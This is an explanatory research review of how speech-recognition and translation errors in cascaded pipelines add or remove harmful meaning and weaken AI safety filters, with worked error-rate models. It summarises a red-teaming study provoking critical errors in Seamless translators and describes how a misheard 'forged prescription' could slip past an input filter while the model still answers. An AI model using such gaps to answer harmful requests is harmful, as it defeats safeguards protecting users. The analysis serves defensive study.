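Costa-jussà and colleagues ran the first large study of what causes added toxicity. Their test set, HolisticBias, puts nearly 600 descriptions of people, such as "disabled" or "50-year-old", into templates like "I am a disabled parent". They translated the resulting 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with Meta's NLLB model, then searched each translation for words on a list of profanities, slurs and sexual terms in that language. The English sentences contained no listed words, so any match counted as added toxicity.

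The rate varied from 0% to 5%. The upper limit is partly artificial because the researchers excluded languages above 5%, judging their word lists to be faulty. All but 13 languages had rates below 1%. The six above 2% were Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Most of these have little translated text for a model to learn from, but Indonesian and Tswana have more.

Among the demographic terms, those for sexual orientation had the highest rate of added harmful meaning, at 1.5% of translations, followed by gender and sex at 0.7% and ability at 0.4%. People who describe themselves in these terms therefore run a higher risk of being mistranslated in this way. Nonsense words in the same position had an even higher rate, 3.0%, so unfamiliar words may be part of the problem. The errors also depended on the rest of the sentence, so a developer who tried a word in only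 one or two sentences could easily miss the fault. "Queer" appeared in 780 sentences, and its translation was offensive in 374 of them in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan.

Native speakers checked the flagged sentences in eight languages. They agreed with all 1,827 flags in Spanish and all but one of 898 in French, but rejected 36% in Western Persian and 59% in Simplified Chinese, where some listed words also have innocent meanings. The checkers also read 276 French translations that the list had not flagged and found offensive variants of listed words in 8 (2.9%), ignoring insults unrelated to any listed word. The researchers drew this sample from the riskiest kinds of sentence, so the 2.9% does not apply to the whole set. The list had flagged only 0.19% of all French translations, and the true rate was probably higher.

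To find the cause, the researchers used a method called ALTI+, which estimates how much each earlier word influenced each word of the output. Let r(t, s) be the influence of source word s on output word t. The source contribution to that output word is the sum over the whole source sentence S:

C(t) = Σ r(t, s), for all s in S

Each translated word is influenced partly by the source sentence and partly by the words that the translator has already written. The researchers treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of likely hallucination. Among words that translated a demographic term, 54% of the toxic ones were below this threshold, compared with 45% of the harmless ones. The difference in source contribution between toxic and harmless translations was statistically significant in 84% of the languages with any toxicity. But nearly half of the toxic words had a source contribution of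 40% or more, which suggests mistranslation rather than hallucination, as when "gangly" became the Catalan for "bastard".

Low source contribution is too weak a signal to flag toxic translations on its own. The researchers combined it with a stability test, which checked whether the translation of a description stayed the same when they changed the noun beside it. Flagging every translation that failed both tests would catch 22% of the toxic translations but flag 11% of all translations. More than 99% of the flags would be false alarms.

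### What Meta's speech translators did

Meta's next translators accepted speech directly. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports added toxicity in 0.15% of outputs on Fleurs, a collection of sentences read aloud. On HolisticBias, the rate was 0.19% for translation into text and 0.13% for translation into speech. These figures again rely on word lists to detect toxicity.

*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) describes a fix called MinTox, which checks translated output for toxic words. If it finds any, it checks the source, and if the source has none, it bans those words and translates the sentence again. This removed between 25% and 95% of added toxicity without significantly lowering translation quality. MinTox does not address toxicity that a translation has removed, and it cannot ban a word that its detector does not recognise.

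Removed toxicity was a common error in a red-teaming study by Ropers and colleagues, in which Meta employees who spoke at least two languages tried to provoke critical errors in two later Seamless models. They used slang, tongue twisters, rare words, numbers, medical instructions and unusual ways of speaking. With SeamlessM4T v2, 93 of 438 attempts produced a critical error in the translated text. Toxicity accounted for 35 of these errors, numbers for 14, gender for 13 and reversed meaning for 11. The translation deleted toxicity in 48% of the toxicity errors, added it in about 25%, and made the language stronger or weaker in the rest.

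With the second model, SeamlessExpressive, 168 of 1,168 attempts produced critical errors in text, and about 28% of the toxicity errors were deletions. The participants used different sentences for the two models, so the results do not show which is safer. They also do not show how often ordinary users would meet an error, since the participants were trying to cause them. But the deletions matter for safety filters. A study that counts only added toxicity, like the one by Costa-jussà and colleagues, cannot detect when translation removes harmful meaning.

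Ropers and colleagues also tested inputs that were not designed to cause errors. They had SeamlessM4T v2 translate English sentences, read in various styles, into German, French, Russian and Spanish. Of the 95 translations they checked, 27 were wholly or mostly unrelated to the source. For recordings of noise and music, the model invented text in 22 of 27 cases when the target language was German, but in only 10 of 80 for the other three languages, where it usually wrote a caption such as "epic music" instead. BLASER identified these failures almost perfectly. An automatic check can therefore catch a translation that is unrelated to its source, even though it is poor at detecting a single dangerous word.

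### Translators built on language models

Developers now often use large language models as translators, and measurements from 2026 suggest that these models add less toxicity when translating into English. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares two language models with two models of the older encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the source and another writes the translation. The test covered 207 languages and used a trained classifier instead of word lists. Because such a classifier may rate some languages as more toxic than others, the researchers subtracted each language's average score on harmless text, μ, from the raw score z:

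Δ = (z_translation − μ_translation) − (z_source − μ_source)

They flagged a translation if Δ exceeded a set threshold and the classifier gave the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic.

| Translator | Design | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-3B | encoder-decoder | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | encoder-decoder | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | language model | 0.52% | 0.06% |
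| Gemma-3-27B | language model | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Every system was flagged more often when translating into English, the direction that translate-then-classify uses. Even Gemma's rate is one sentence in 400. The classifier may account for part of the difference between directions, if it recognises English insults more readily than those in other languages. The test sentences were harmless and professionally written, and *Omnilingual MT* acknowledges that they may be poor at triggering added toxicity. The table is therefore better evidence of which translator is safer than of how often toxicity would be added to slang or angry speech. It doesn't measure deleted toxicity, because the source sentences contained none.

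Recent models also handle negation well, at least in clear written sentences. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Each sentence had an affirmative and a negative version. Every model preserved whether the main clause was affirmative or negative in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English. Some of the failures were missing or unclear clauses, so the reversal rate was lower than the failure rate.

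The researchers chose sentences with plain negation, leaving out words such as "never" and cases where it was unclear what "not" applied to, though both are common in casual speech. In one of their control experiments, random disturbances to a model's internal state removed up to 8% of negations but typically inserted none. If ordinary errors follow the same pattern, "I'm not going to hurt you" is more likely to become a threat than "I'm going to hurt you" is to become a reassurance.

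Searching for negative words can overcount these errors. In a separate set of short sentences, a program that used this method rejected 49 translations from Chinese into English. On inspection, 44 of them had just used an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

A language model can mishandle a negation even when the translation preserves it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent language models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For instance, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

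A second language model could check each translation against its source, but results so far are uneven. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested how well models label translations as acceptable or critically wrong, using a correlation coefficient on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After extra training on about 170,000 examples, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.94 on a collection that included artificially created errors and 0.92 on a 2022 benchmark, but only 0.51 on a 2021 benchmark with subtler changes of meaning. The best result on the 2021 benchmark without the extra training was 0.42, from combining the votes from three runs of GPT-4o. This was slightly below the 0.46 of XLM-R-large, an older and much smaller model. Newer language models may do better. All three collections contain translations from English into German, whereas an English-language filter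 depends on translation into English.

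## Does the language model repair the errors it receives?

A language model can repair an error if the rest of the text still indicates what the speaker meant. It can read "Set a timer for ten minuets" as "ten minutes" because timers are set for a length of time. But if a user says "Cancel my seven o'clock alarm" and the recogniser writes "eleven", the result is still an ordinary request, so the model will cancel the wrong alarm.

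Even an ideal reader could not catch every recognition error from the transcript alone. Suppose users say "seven" and "eleven" equally often, and the recogniser writes "eleven" for 97% of spoken "elevens" and 3% of spoken "sevens". When a transcript contains "eleven", the chance that it is right is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.03), or 97%. The best policy is to accept the word every time, which is wrong in 3% of cases, and nothing in the text shows which ones.

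Translation can remove a further clue to the intended word. A Spanish speaker who reads *amigas* ("friends") in a question about killing things in the kitchen may think of the similar-sounding *hormigas* ("ants"). The English words sound nothing alike, so a model that receives only the translation has less evidence of the intended word.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, altered written test questions to imitate typing mistakes and speech transcripts. They then gave 164 maths problems to the model Qwen3-8B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Replacing random letters lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning but had no measurable effect with it. Rewording the problems as casual speech lowered accuracy by 6.4 points without reasoning and 5.5 with it. When another model had compressed the problems into concise prose, accuracy fell further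 with reasoning (33.5 points) than without it (27.0). A misspelt word is visibly wrong and usually still recognisable, while a compressed problem reads well even if a detail is missing. The study did not use a real speech recogniser, so it shows which damage a model can undo but not how often recognition causes it.

Models also miss errors that look odd. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and a small language model then chose the wrong object and action.

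### Korean questions in noise

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested whether stronger language models recover better from transcription errors. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the results with Whisper large-v3. Four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then answered each question using its transcript and an undamaged written passage. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

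| Loudness of speech relative to noise | Characters wrong in transcript | Share of clean-text score kept |
|---|---|---|
| +20 dB | 3.5% | 99% |
| +5 dB | 6.9% | 96–97% |
| 0 dB (equally loud) | 11.4% | 93–94% |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 81–84% |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 63–71% |

Scores on clean text ranged from 0.663 for SOLAR-10.7B to 0.870 for EXAONE-3.5-32B, but noise lowered them by similar proportions. In the worst noise, SOLAR, the weakest model, kept the largest share of its clean-text score. Jung and Choi conclude that the loss comes mainly from speech recognition and that a better language model does little to reverse it.

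The passages probably made errors easier to repair than they would be for a voice assistant, which has no passage to draw on when someone asks it a standalone question. In one example, "the calendar of the Qing dynasty" became "the calendar of the first dynasty", but the passage was about the Qing calendar.

Very small errors also lowered scores. In 1,206 cases, the transcript differed from the question by one character. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.647 on these cases, compared with 0.819 on the full question set as clean text. In 88% of the one-character cases, the character belonged to a content word rather than a grammatical particle. Many Korean word elements of Chinese origin are a single syllable, written as one character, so one wrong character can produce a different word.

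Jung and Choi also told the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors, and asked them to interpret its original intent. This changed the average F1 of the two largest models by less than 0.006 and lowered SOLAR's by 0.037. The warning did not identify the wrong word or include the one the speaker had said.

Names are especially hard to restore, because many names fit the same sentence. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) used synthetic voices with four English accents to ask questions that required several documents to answer. Damaged names accounted for 87% to 96% of the failures on one set of questions and 54% to 82% on two others. Replacing each name with the closest-sounding one in the document collection left most of the loss in place.

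### Cleaner sound, wrong request

Removing noise before speech recognition can turn a noisy but usable recording into a fluent transcript with a different meaning. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) used Whisper to transcribe 2,974 recordings of spoken commands and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to sort each transcript into one of 77 intents, such as booking transport. They repeated this with noise added to the recordings, and again after a program called MetricGAN+ had reduced that noise.

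MetricGAN+ raised PESQ, a standard automatic estimate of how good speech sounds, from 1.76 to 1.94. But the share of recordings assigned a different intent from their clean versions rose from 13.5% to 31.8%. Some of those changes corrected mistakes made on the clean recordings, so Fela and Mowlaee checked them against the true intents. There were 3.3 regressions (right on the clean recording, wrong on the altered one) for every correction with noise alone, and 7.6 with MetricGAN+.

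The new transcripts often looked normal. "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go", and "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you". Nearly half of the regressions fell into two catch-all categories, one for greetings and one for miscellaneous remarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model tested on part of the data, still assigned a different intent to 29.4% of the recordings cleaned by MetricGAN+ and 15.4% of the noisy ones.

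Echo was worse. When the microphone also picked up another voice from a loudspeaker, Whisper often transcribed that voice instead of the user's, and the intent changed in 83.6% of recordings. An echo canceller reduced this to 40.4%.

### Correcting the transcript first

A developer can have a language model correct the transcript before the filter and the assistant receive it. In 2023, He and Garner asked GPT-3.5 to correct 1,000 faulty transcripts, and the word error rate rose from 25.6% to 32.4% (*Can ChatGPT Detect Intent?*). Most sentences became more fluent, but the recognition errors remained. They suspected that a model trained on text knew too little about pronunciation. That weakness has probably shrunk since. ChatGPT could identify only 10% of well-known places from their romanised Chinese names, while the newer GPT-4 identified all of them.

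Models also made up corrections. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V2 a simple instruction to correct Mandarin transcripts, and the character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text. Their examples of bad corrections include a refusal to answer "where is the nist hotel", a made-up continuation of a story, and a blank output for a sentence about putting out a fire. In a safety pipeline, a blank output would leave the filter nothing to check.

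Fang and colleagues built a three-stage framework to prevent this:

1. The model decides whether the transcript contains an error. If it finds none, the transcript stays unchanged.
2. The model locates the doubtful word, works out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and picks one. It tries again until it is more confident in the new sentence than in the old one, or reaches a limit.
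3. The model checks that the answer has the required format and that it completed every step. If the check fails, the system keeps the original.

The framework lowered the character error rate to 4.69%, slightly below the rate without correction. It fully corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. None of the stages uses the audio, so a fluent transcript of the wrong words can pass the first stage as error-free.

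Average error rates hide this kind of damage. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, split the improvement in word error rate into three parts:

ΔWER = (R − D + I) / W

R is the number of wrong words the corrector fixed, D is the number of correct words it made wrong, I is the net number of surplus words it removed, and W is the number of words spoken. A corrector can therefore make many correct words wrong and still reduce the total number of errors.

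When Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own transcripts without the audio, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of those that had been correct, depending on the collection of recordings. With the audio, it did so in 1% to 3%. Some of these errors were only spelling changes, and the instructions differed between the two conditions, so the audio may not explain the whole gap. Voxtral, a model that rarely edits, did not show the same pattern.

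The examples show how correction can create or remove a medical meaning. Without the audio, Gemini changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another case the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". Without the audio, the corrector changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid, but with the audio it restored the right name. In a question to a voice assistant, the text-only correction would have caused harm gain by turning a misspelling that a drug filter might have ignored into the name of an opioid.

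Rewriting for readability doesn't remove reversals either. In *AI_LectureNote*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 sentences from Korean-English medical lectures in which a direction mattered, such as "hypo-" (too low) or "hyper-" (too high). OpenAI's whisper-1 got the direction wrong in 7. After a language model tidied the transcript, 8 were wrong and 3 had lost the direction. With a newer recogniser, failures rose from 11 to 13 after tidying. This was a pilot with four lectures and one annotator, so the increases may be due to chance.

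### When the audio and the transcript disagree

A model that receives the audio as well as a transcript has the evidence to catch an error, but may not use it. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, paired recordings of natural speech with transcripts in which one detail was different: a number, a time, an adjective or a negation. The 57,602 pairs covered eight languages. Each model had to answer a question about the altered detail, with a warning that the transcript might be incorrect and an instruction to rely on the audio. The measure was the share of answers that followed the text:

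text dominance = T / (T + A)

T counts answers that matched the transcript and A those that matched the audio.

| Model | All pairs | English | Chinese | Transcript with an added "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 37.0% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% | 69.4% |

Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, so mishearing doesn't explain these results. When Billa replaced the audio with an accurate transcript, so that the model had to choose between two texts, Gemini followed the wrong one only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. The models could extract the right detail from speech but gave it too little weight when it conflicted with written text. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) rebuilt the test with synthetic speech, varied whether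 the audio or the text came first, and again found a strong preference for text.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the transcript in 19.0% of cases with the standard warning, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told that the transcript had been deliberately corrupted. Asking the model to transcribe the audio before answering raised the rate to 33.0%. Unlike the Korean models, Gemini could also use the audio, so a warning could help. But every transcript in this test was wrong, so the results don't show how much such a strong warning would reduce accuracy when the transcript is right. Dropped negations were also the most persistent errors, and Gemini followed 8.9% of the transcripts that had lost a "not" even with the strongest warning.

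### Asking the speaker

The speaker can supply information that is missing from the transcript. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a program that finds doubtful parts of a live transcript and asks the speaker to repeat them. It uses the recogniser's internal signals as well as the words, so it can flag a doubtful word in a fluent sentence. Repetition cut the word error rate by up to 24%. When the program was set so that 70% of its flags were right, it found between 10% and 49% of the wrong word fragments, depending on the recordings, so it still missed most of them.

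*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when told to analyse it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. Commercial voice agents do check what they hear, but often fail to correct their errors. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) had three such agents collect names, addresses, drug names and other details from simulated callers. The agents' first versions were wrong in 42% to 69% of cases. When an agent checked a wrong version with the caller, it ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time. A text-based agent completed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty lay in hearing and repair. A fixed procedure of spelling, reading back and confirming raised the share of tasks that agents completed under all three test conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call.

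### Harmful requests

These experiments used ordinary questions, commands and dictation, so their error rates do not measure how often harm gain or harm loss occurs. Mistaking "seven" for "eleven" sets an alarm for the wrong time but would rarely change a safety verdict. A lost "not" or a changed drug name could change the verdict, and models repaired both kinds of error badly.

When a model repairs a doubtful word, it tends to choose a likely one. Most requests are harmless, so this should often help, for instance by turning "kill the friends in the kitchen" back into a question about ants. But it could also lead the model to misread a real threat as harmless, and the likelier word is sometimes the harmful one, as "oxycontin" shows. None of these studies measured how often each of these outcomes occurs.

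Successful repair can cause a safety problem, because the input filter and the language model may interpret the same text differently. Suppose a user asks how to write a forged prescription and the recogniser writes "forest prescription". The filter may pass the phrase, while a capable model infers that the user meant "forged". If the model then answers instead of refusing, only the output filter can stop the reply.

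## How do small errors add up across the stages?

A simple model shows how errors of a few per cent at each stage can lower a filter's detection rate by several percentage points and increase its false alarms by more than 50%.

### Two error rates for each stage

Each stage has a loss rate m, the share of harmful inputs that it turns into harmless-looking text, and a gain rate g, the share of harmless inputs that it turns into harmful-looking text. The rates are m1 and g1 for recognition, and m2 and g2 for translation.

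A harmful utterance can reach the filter looking harmless in two ways. Recognition may remove the harm and translation fail to put any back, which happens with probability m1(1 − g2). Or recognition may keep the harm and translation remove it, with probability (1 − m1)m2. The same reasoning applies to harmless utterances, so the rates for the two stages together are:

m = m1(1 − g2) + (1 − m1)m2

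g = g1(1 − m2) + (1 − g1)g2

The filter then flags a share t of the texts that look harmful (its detection rate) and a share f of those that look harmless (its false-alarm rate). Measured against what people actually said, its rates become:

effective detection = (1 − m)t + mf

effective false alarms = (1 − g)f + gt

The term mf covers threats that the filter flags by luck, after the text has lost the threat.

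Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 incoming utterances are harmful. Assume, with invented numbers, loss rates of m1 = 3% and m2 = 6%, gain rates of g1 = 0.5% and g2 = 1%, t = 90% and f = 2%. The combined loss rate is then 8.79%, and the combined gain rate is 1.465%.

| | No recognition or translation errors | With the assumed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful utterances that look harmless | 0 | 88 |
| Harmless utterances that look harmful | 0 | 1,450 |
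| Harmful utterances flagged (of 1,000) | 900 | 823 |
| Harmless utterances flagged (of 99,000) | 1,980 | 3,256 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 20% |

The errors remove 77 detections and add 1,276 false alarms, even though the loss rate is six times the gain rate. Harmless utterances outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small gain rate produces many false alarms.

Even with a perfect filter (t = 100%, f = 0%), the system would miss 88 harmful utterances and flag 1,450 harmless ones, and only 39% of its flags would be right. Halving translation's gain rate from 1% to 0.5% would remove about 430 of the original filter's false alarms, while halving translation's loss rate would catch only about 26 more harmful utterances. Which improvement matters more depends on the product, since a missed suicide threat may matter more than hundreds of unnecessary refusals.

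The gap between the filter's detection rate and its false-alarm rate measures how well it separates harmful speech from harmless speech. According to the formulas, each stage multiplies that gap by 1 − m − g, with its own values of m and g, so errors build up as the chain gets longer. In the example, recognition multiplies the gap by 0.965 and translation by 0.93, which shrinks it from 88 points to 79.

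If every stage turns harmful content into harmless content, and the reverse, at the same rate p, the error rate after n stages is (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2, a standard result that *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) gives for chains of noisy channels. With p = 5%, the error rate is 9.5% after two stages and 13.6% after three. As the chain gets longer, the rate approaches 50%, at which the final text would give no clue to whether the speech was harmful.

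### When harm is rare

Probably fewer than one in a hundred utterances on a general-purpose service are harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) detected policy violations in 0.01% of the 300 billion pieces of content that users uploaded in the last quarter of 2024. That figure covers every kind of content and leaves out undetected violations.

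If p is now the share of utterances that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With the error rates from the example, this share falls as follows.

| Harmful utterances | Flags that are right, no errors | Flags that are right, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.45% | 0.25% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in software that detects computer intrusions. Axelsson imagined a site producing a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even software that detects every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson believed that staff would soon learn to ignore alarms that were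 mostly false, but did not test this. Moderators who mostly receive mangled transcripts of harmless speech could become careless in the same way, and a product that automatically blocks flagged requests would refuse many harmless ones.

Published precision (the share of flags that are right) can therefore mislead, because it depends on how much of the test set is harmful. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the company's open-source classifier, which works directly on audio, detects 61% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For English, the model's documentation gives a detection rate of 67.9% and a precision of 68.5%. These figures imply that about 3% of the English test clips contained abuse. If only 0.05% of clips contained abuse, about 3% of the classifier's flags would be right.

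### Errors that cluster

The model applies the same rates to every speaker, but recognition errors are much more common for some accents than for others. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested 12 openly available recognisers on role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had a word error rate of 4.7% for Australian speakers, 5.0% for general American speakers and 10.9% for Singaporean speakers.

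Newer recognisers have not reliably closed the gaps in error rates between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that produced the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

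When errors cluster among certain users, detection can become far worse for them while the overall rate stays almost unchanged. Suppose that for a tenth of users, recognition loses the harmful meaning in 12% of harmful utterances and translation loses it in 15%, compared with 2% and 5% for everyone else. The averages are still 3% and 6%, and if harmful speech is equally common in both groups, overall detection is still 82%. But detection is 84% for the majority and 68% for the other tenth, a gap that a developer who checks only the average would miss.

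Recognition error rates also depend on the content. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a test of African-accented English, most recognisers had word error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands, which are the details a fraud check needs. Filter accuracy varies by language. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, Roblox's classifier detects 75.2% of abuse in Polish but 29.5% in Czech. If a language has both a poor recogniser and a poor filter, a calculation from average rates will overstate how much harm the system catches.

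Repeating a sentence may not help, because many errors are systematic. *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, found that most word substitutions came from regular confusions between similar sounds. A speaker whose pronunciation triggers one of these confusions may trigger it every time.

### Does one stage's error make the next stage worse?

The model also assumes that translation has the same error rates whether or not the transcript is correct. This may not hold, because developers usually train translation software on clean text. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (2020) lists the mismatch between clean training text and faulty transcripts among the standard weaknesses of cascades, and notes that researchers often do not analyse it explicitly. If transcript errors cause more translation errors, a value of m2 measured on clean text will be too low.

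In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) partly test how errors add up. They collected 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as correct text, machine transcripts, machine translations into English, and translations of the machine transcripts. Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5. With correct Telugu text, the answers averaged 3.63. The table shows how many points lower the average was under the other conditions.

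| Recogniser and translator | Recognition errors only | Translation only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless, Seamless | 0.23 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Seamless, Indic MT | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| IndicWhisper, Seamless | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| IndicWhisper, Indic MT | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

In Akkiraju and colleagues' figures, the combined loss is roughly the sum of the separate losses, or somewhat less, although they conclude that errors compound across the stages. This is close to the model's result, in which losses of 3% and 6% combine to 8.79%. Once speech recognition has ruined a question, translation can do little further damage. The test measured quiz answers, so safety labels might behave differently.

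A second error can also cancel the first. In the example, translation makes 1% of the harmful utterances that recognition had made look harmless look harmful again, which is 0.03% of all harmful utterances. The restored text need not contain the original threat. If recognition turns a threat to kill somebody into a remark about a bill, and translation then introduces an insult, the flag counts as correct in the model, although a moderator would see the wrong offence.

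With the better recogniser in the Telugu test, transcription lowered the scores of 11.9% of answers and raised the scores of 4.8%. Some of the increases may come from chance variation in Gemini's answers or grades.

### Damaged text that keeps its label

In the model, a text looks either harmful or harmless, but an error can also remove a clue without changing that label, which makes the text harder to classify. Billa gives an example from a general knowledge test. The recogniser transcribed "a mountie", a Canadian police officer, as "Amante" in one question, and the system chose New York instead of the correct answer, Toronto.

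How much transcription errors matter depends on the task. When the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade both misjudged whether a text was positive or negative, the transcript was faulty in 66% of cases. When they made the same mistake about a news topic, the transcript was correct in 81% of cases, so most of those mistakes came from the classification.

Suppose that, in the worked example, another 20% of the harmful utterances reach the filter garbled but still harmful, and that the filter detects 75% of them instead of 90%. It then misses 30 more, and total detections fall from 823 to 793. A study that counts only changed labels would overlook these 30 misses.

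### What later stages cannot recover

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory. It says that processing a signal can preserve or lose information about its source, but cannot add any. Let Y be the correct label, A the audio, T the transcript, E the English translation and V the filter's verdict. In a cascade, each stage receives only the output of the one before:

Y → A → T → E → V

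It follows that:

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; A)

As before, I stands for mutual information. Two neighbouring terms are equal only if the stage between them discards nothing relevant to the label.

*EvA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality inside a single audio model. More training can teach its language model to use the available evidence better, but cannot restore sounds that the audio encoder discarded. The same limit holds for chains of text classifiers. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) tested three classification steps in sequence on 1,321 examples, and the steps got all three labels right in 71.7% of them. Of the errors, 19.6% began at the first step, and improving the other two steps could not have corrected them.

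A later stage can still guess the lost content from prior knowledge, as when a language model takes "forest prescription" to mean "forged prescription". But such guesses work badly for rare harm. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain "I'm going to bill him", and in ten of them the speaker actually said "kill". If nothing else in the text separates the two groups, the best guess is "bill" every time, and the system misses all ten threats. Flagging all 10,000 transcripts would catch the threats but also flag 9,990 remarks about billing.

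The inequality limits only the information that passes along the chain. A filter that also receives the audio, the original transcript or earlier parts of the conversation has another source of evidence. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) found that the recogniser's first choice does not always lead to the best translation, and that combining several candidate transcripts can improve the result. Xie and colleagues gave an audio model a second encoder for non-speech sounds, and its score on one perception test rose from 66.2 to 77.6, although new training data may explain part of the gain.

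Losing information does not always lower accuracy, because a classifier may be unable to use all the information it receives. In the Telugu test, machine translation with Seamless lowered Gemini's score from 3.63 to 2.74, but raised Gemma-3-12B's from 2.01 to 2.28 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.41 to 2.08. The two smaller models were so much better at English than at Telugu that switching to English helped them more than the translation errors hurt them. Translation could likewise help a safety filter that works well only in English.

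## How often does translation change a safety verdict?

The worked example in the last section assumed that translation makes 6% of harmful utterances look harmless and 1% of harmless ones look harmful. Studies of translated text report that safety verdicts change in 5% to 28% of cases. But most of them used a language model as the judge, so their figures mix translation errors with the judge's mistakes. The studies also start from written text, so they leave out speech recognition.

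### Safety prompts in 11 languages

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate English test prompts into 11 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Bengali and Persian. The prompts included 1,213 from four safety test sets that mix harmful and harmless requests. A second model, Gemma-3-12B, labelled each version as harmful or benign without access to the others.

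Translations received the same label as their English source in 92.6% of cases, ranging from 91.2% for Persian to 94.3% for Russian. Of the prompts that Gemma labelled harmful in English, 6.7% were labelled benign after translation. Since 7.4% of all labels changed, more than 7.4% of the prompts labelled benign in English must have been labelled harmful after translation.

These are not error rates for the translator, because Gemma often mislabels English too. Its English labels matched the test sets' own labels only 88.7% of the time. For the translations, the match averaged 86.7%. There are only two possible labels, so whenever Gemma's label changed, it was right about one version and wrong about the other. Let a be the share of prompts that it labelled correctly in English and wrongly in translation, and b the share where the reverse happened:

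a + b = 7.4%

a − b = 88.7% − 86.7% = 2.0%

This gives a = 4.7% and b = 2.7%, so more than a third of the changes replaced a wrong label with the right one. Al Sahili and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy, at most 3.5 points in any language, as a rough indication of how many labels translation changed. The indication is only rough because a translation error and a judge error can cancel out.

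### How meaning can survive when the label changes

Al Sahili and colleagues also gave Gemma each translation beside its English source and had it classify whether the translation preserved the intent (or, for mathematics problems, the content). Gemma classified 99.6% of translations as doing so. Both figures therefore come from the same model, in response to different questions.

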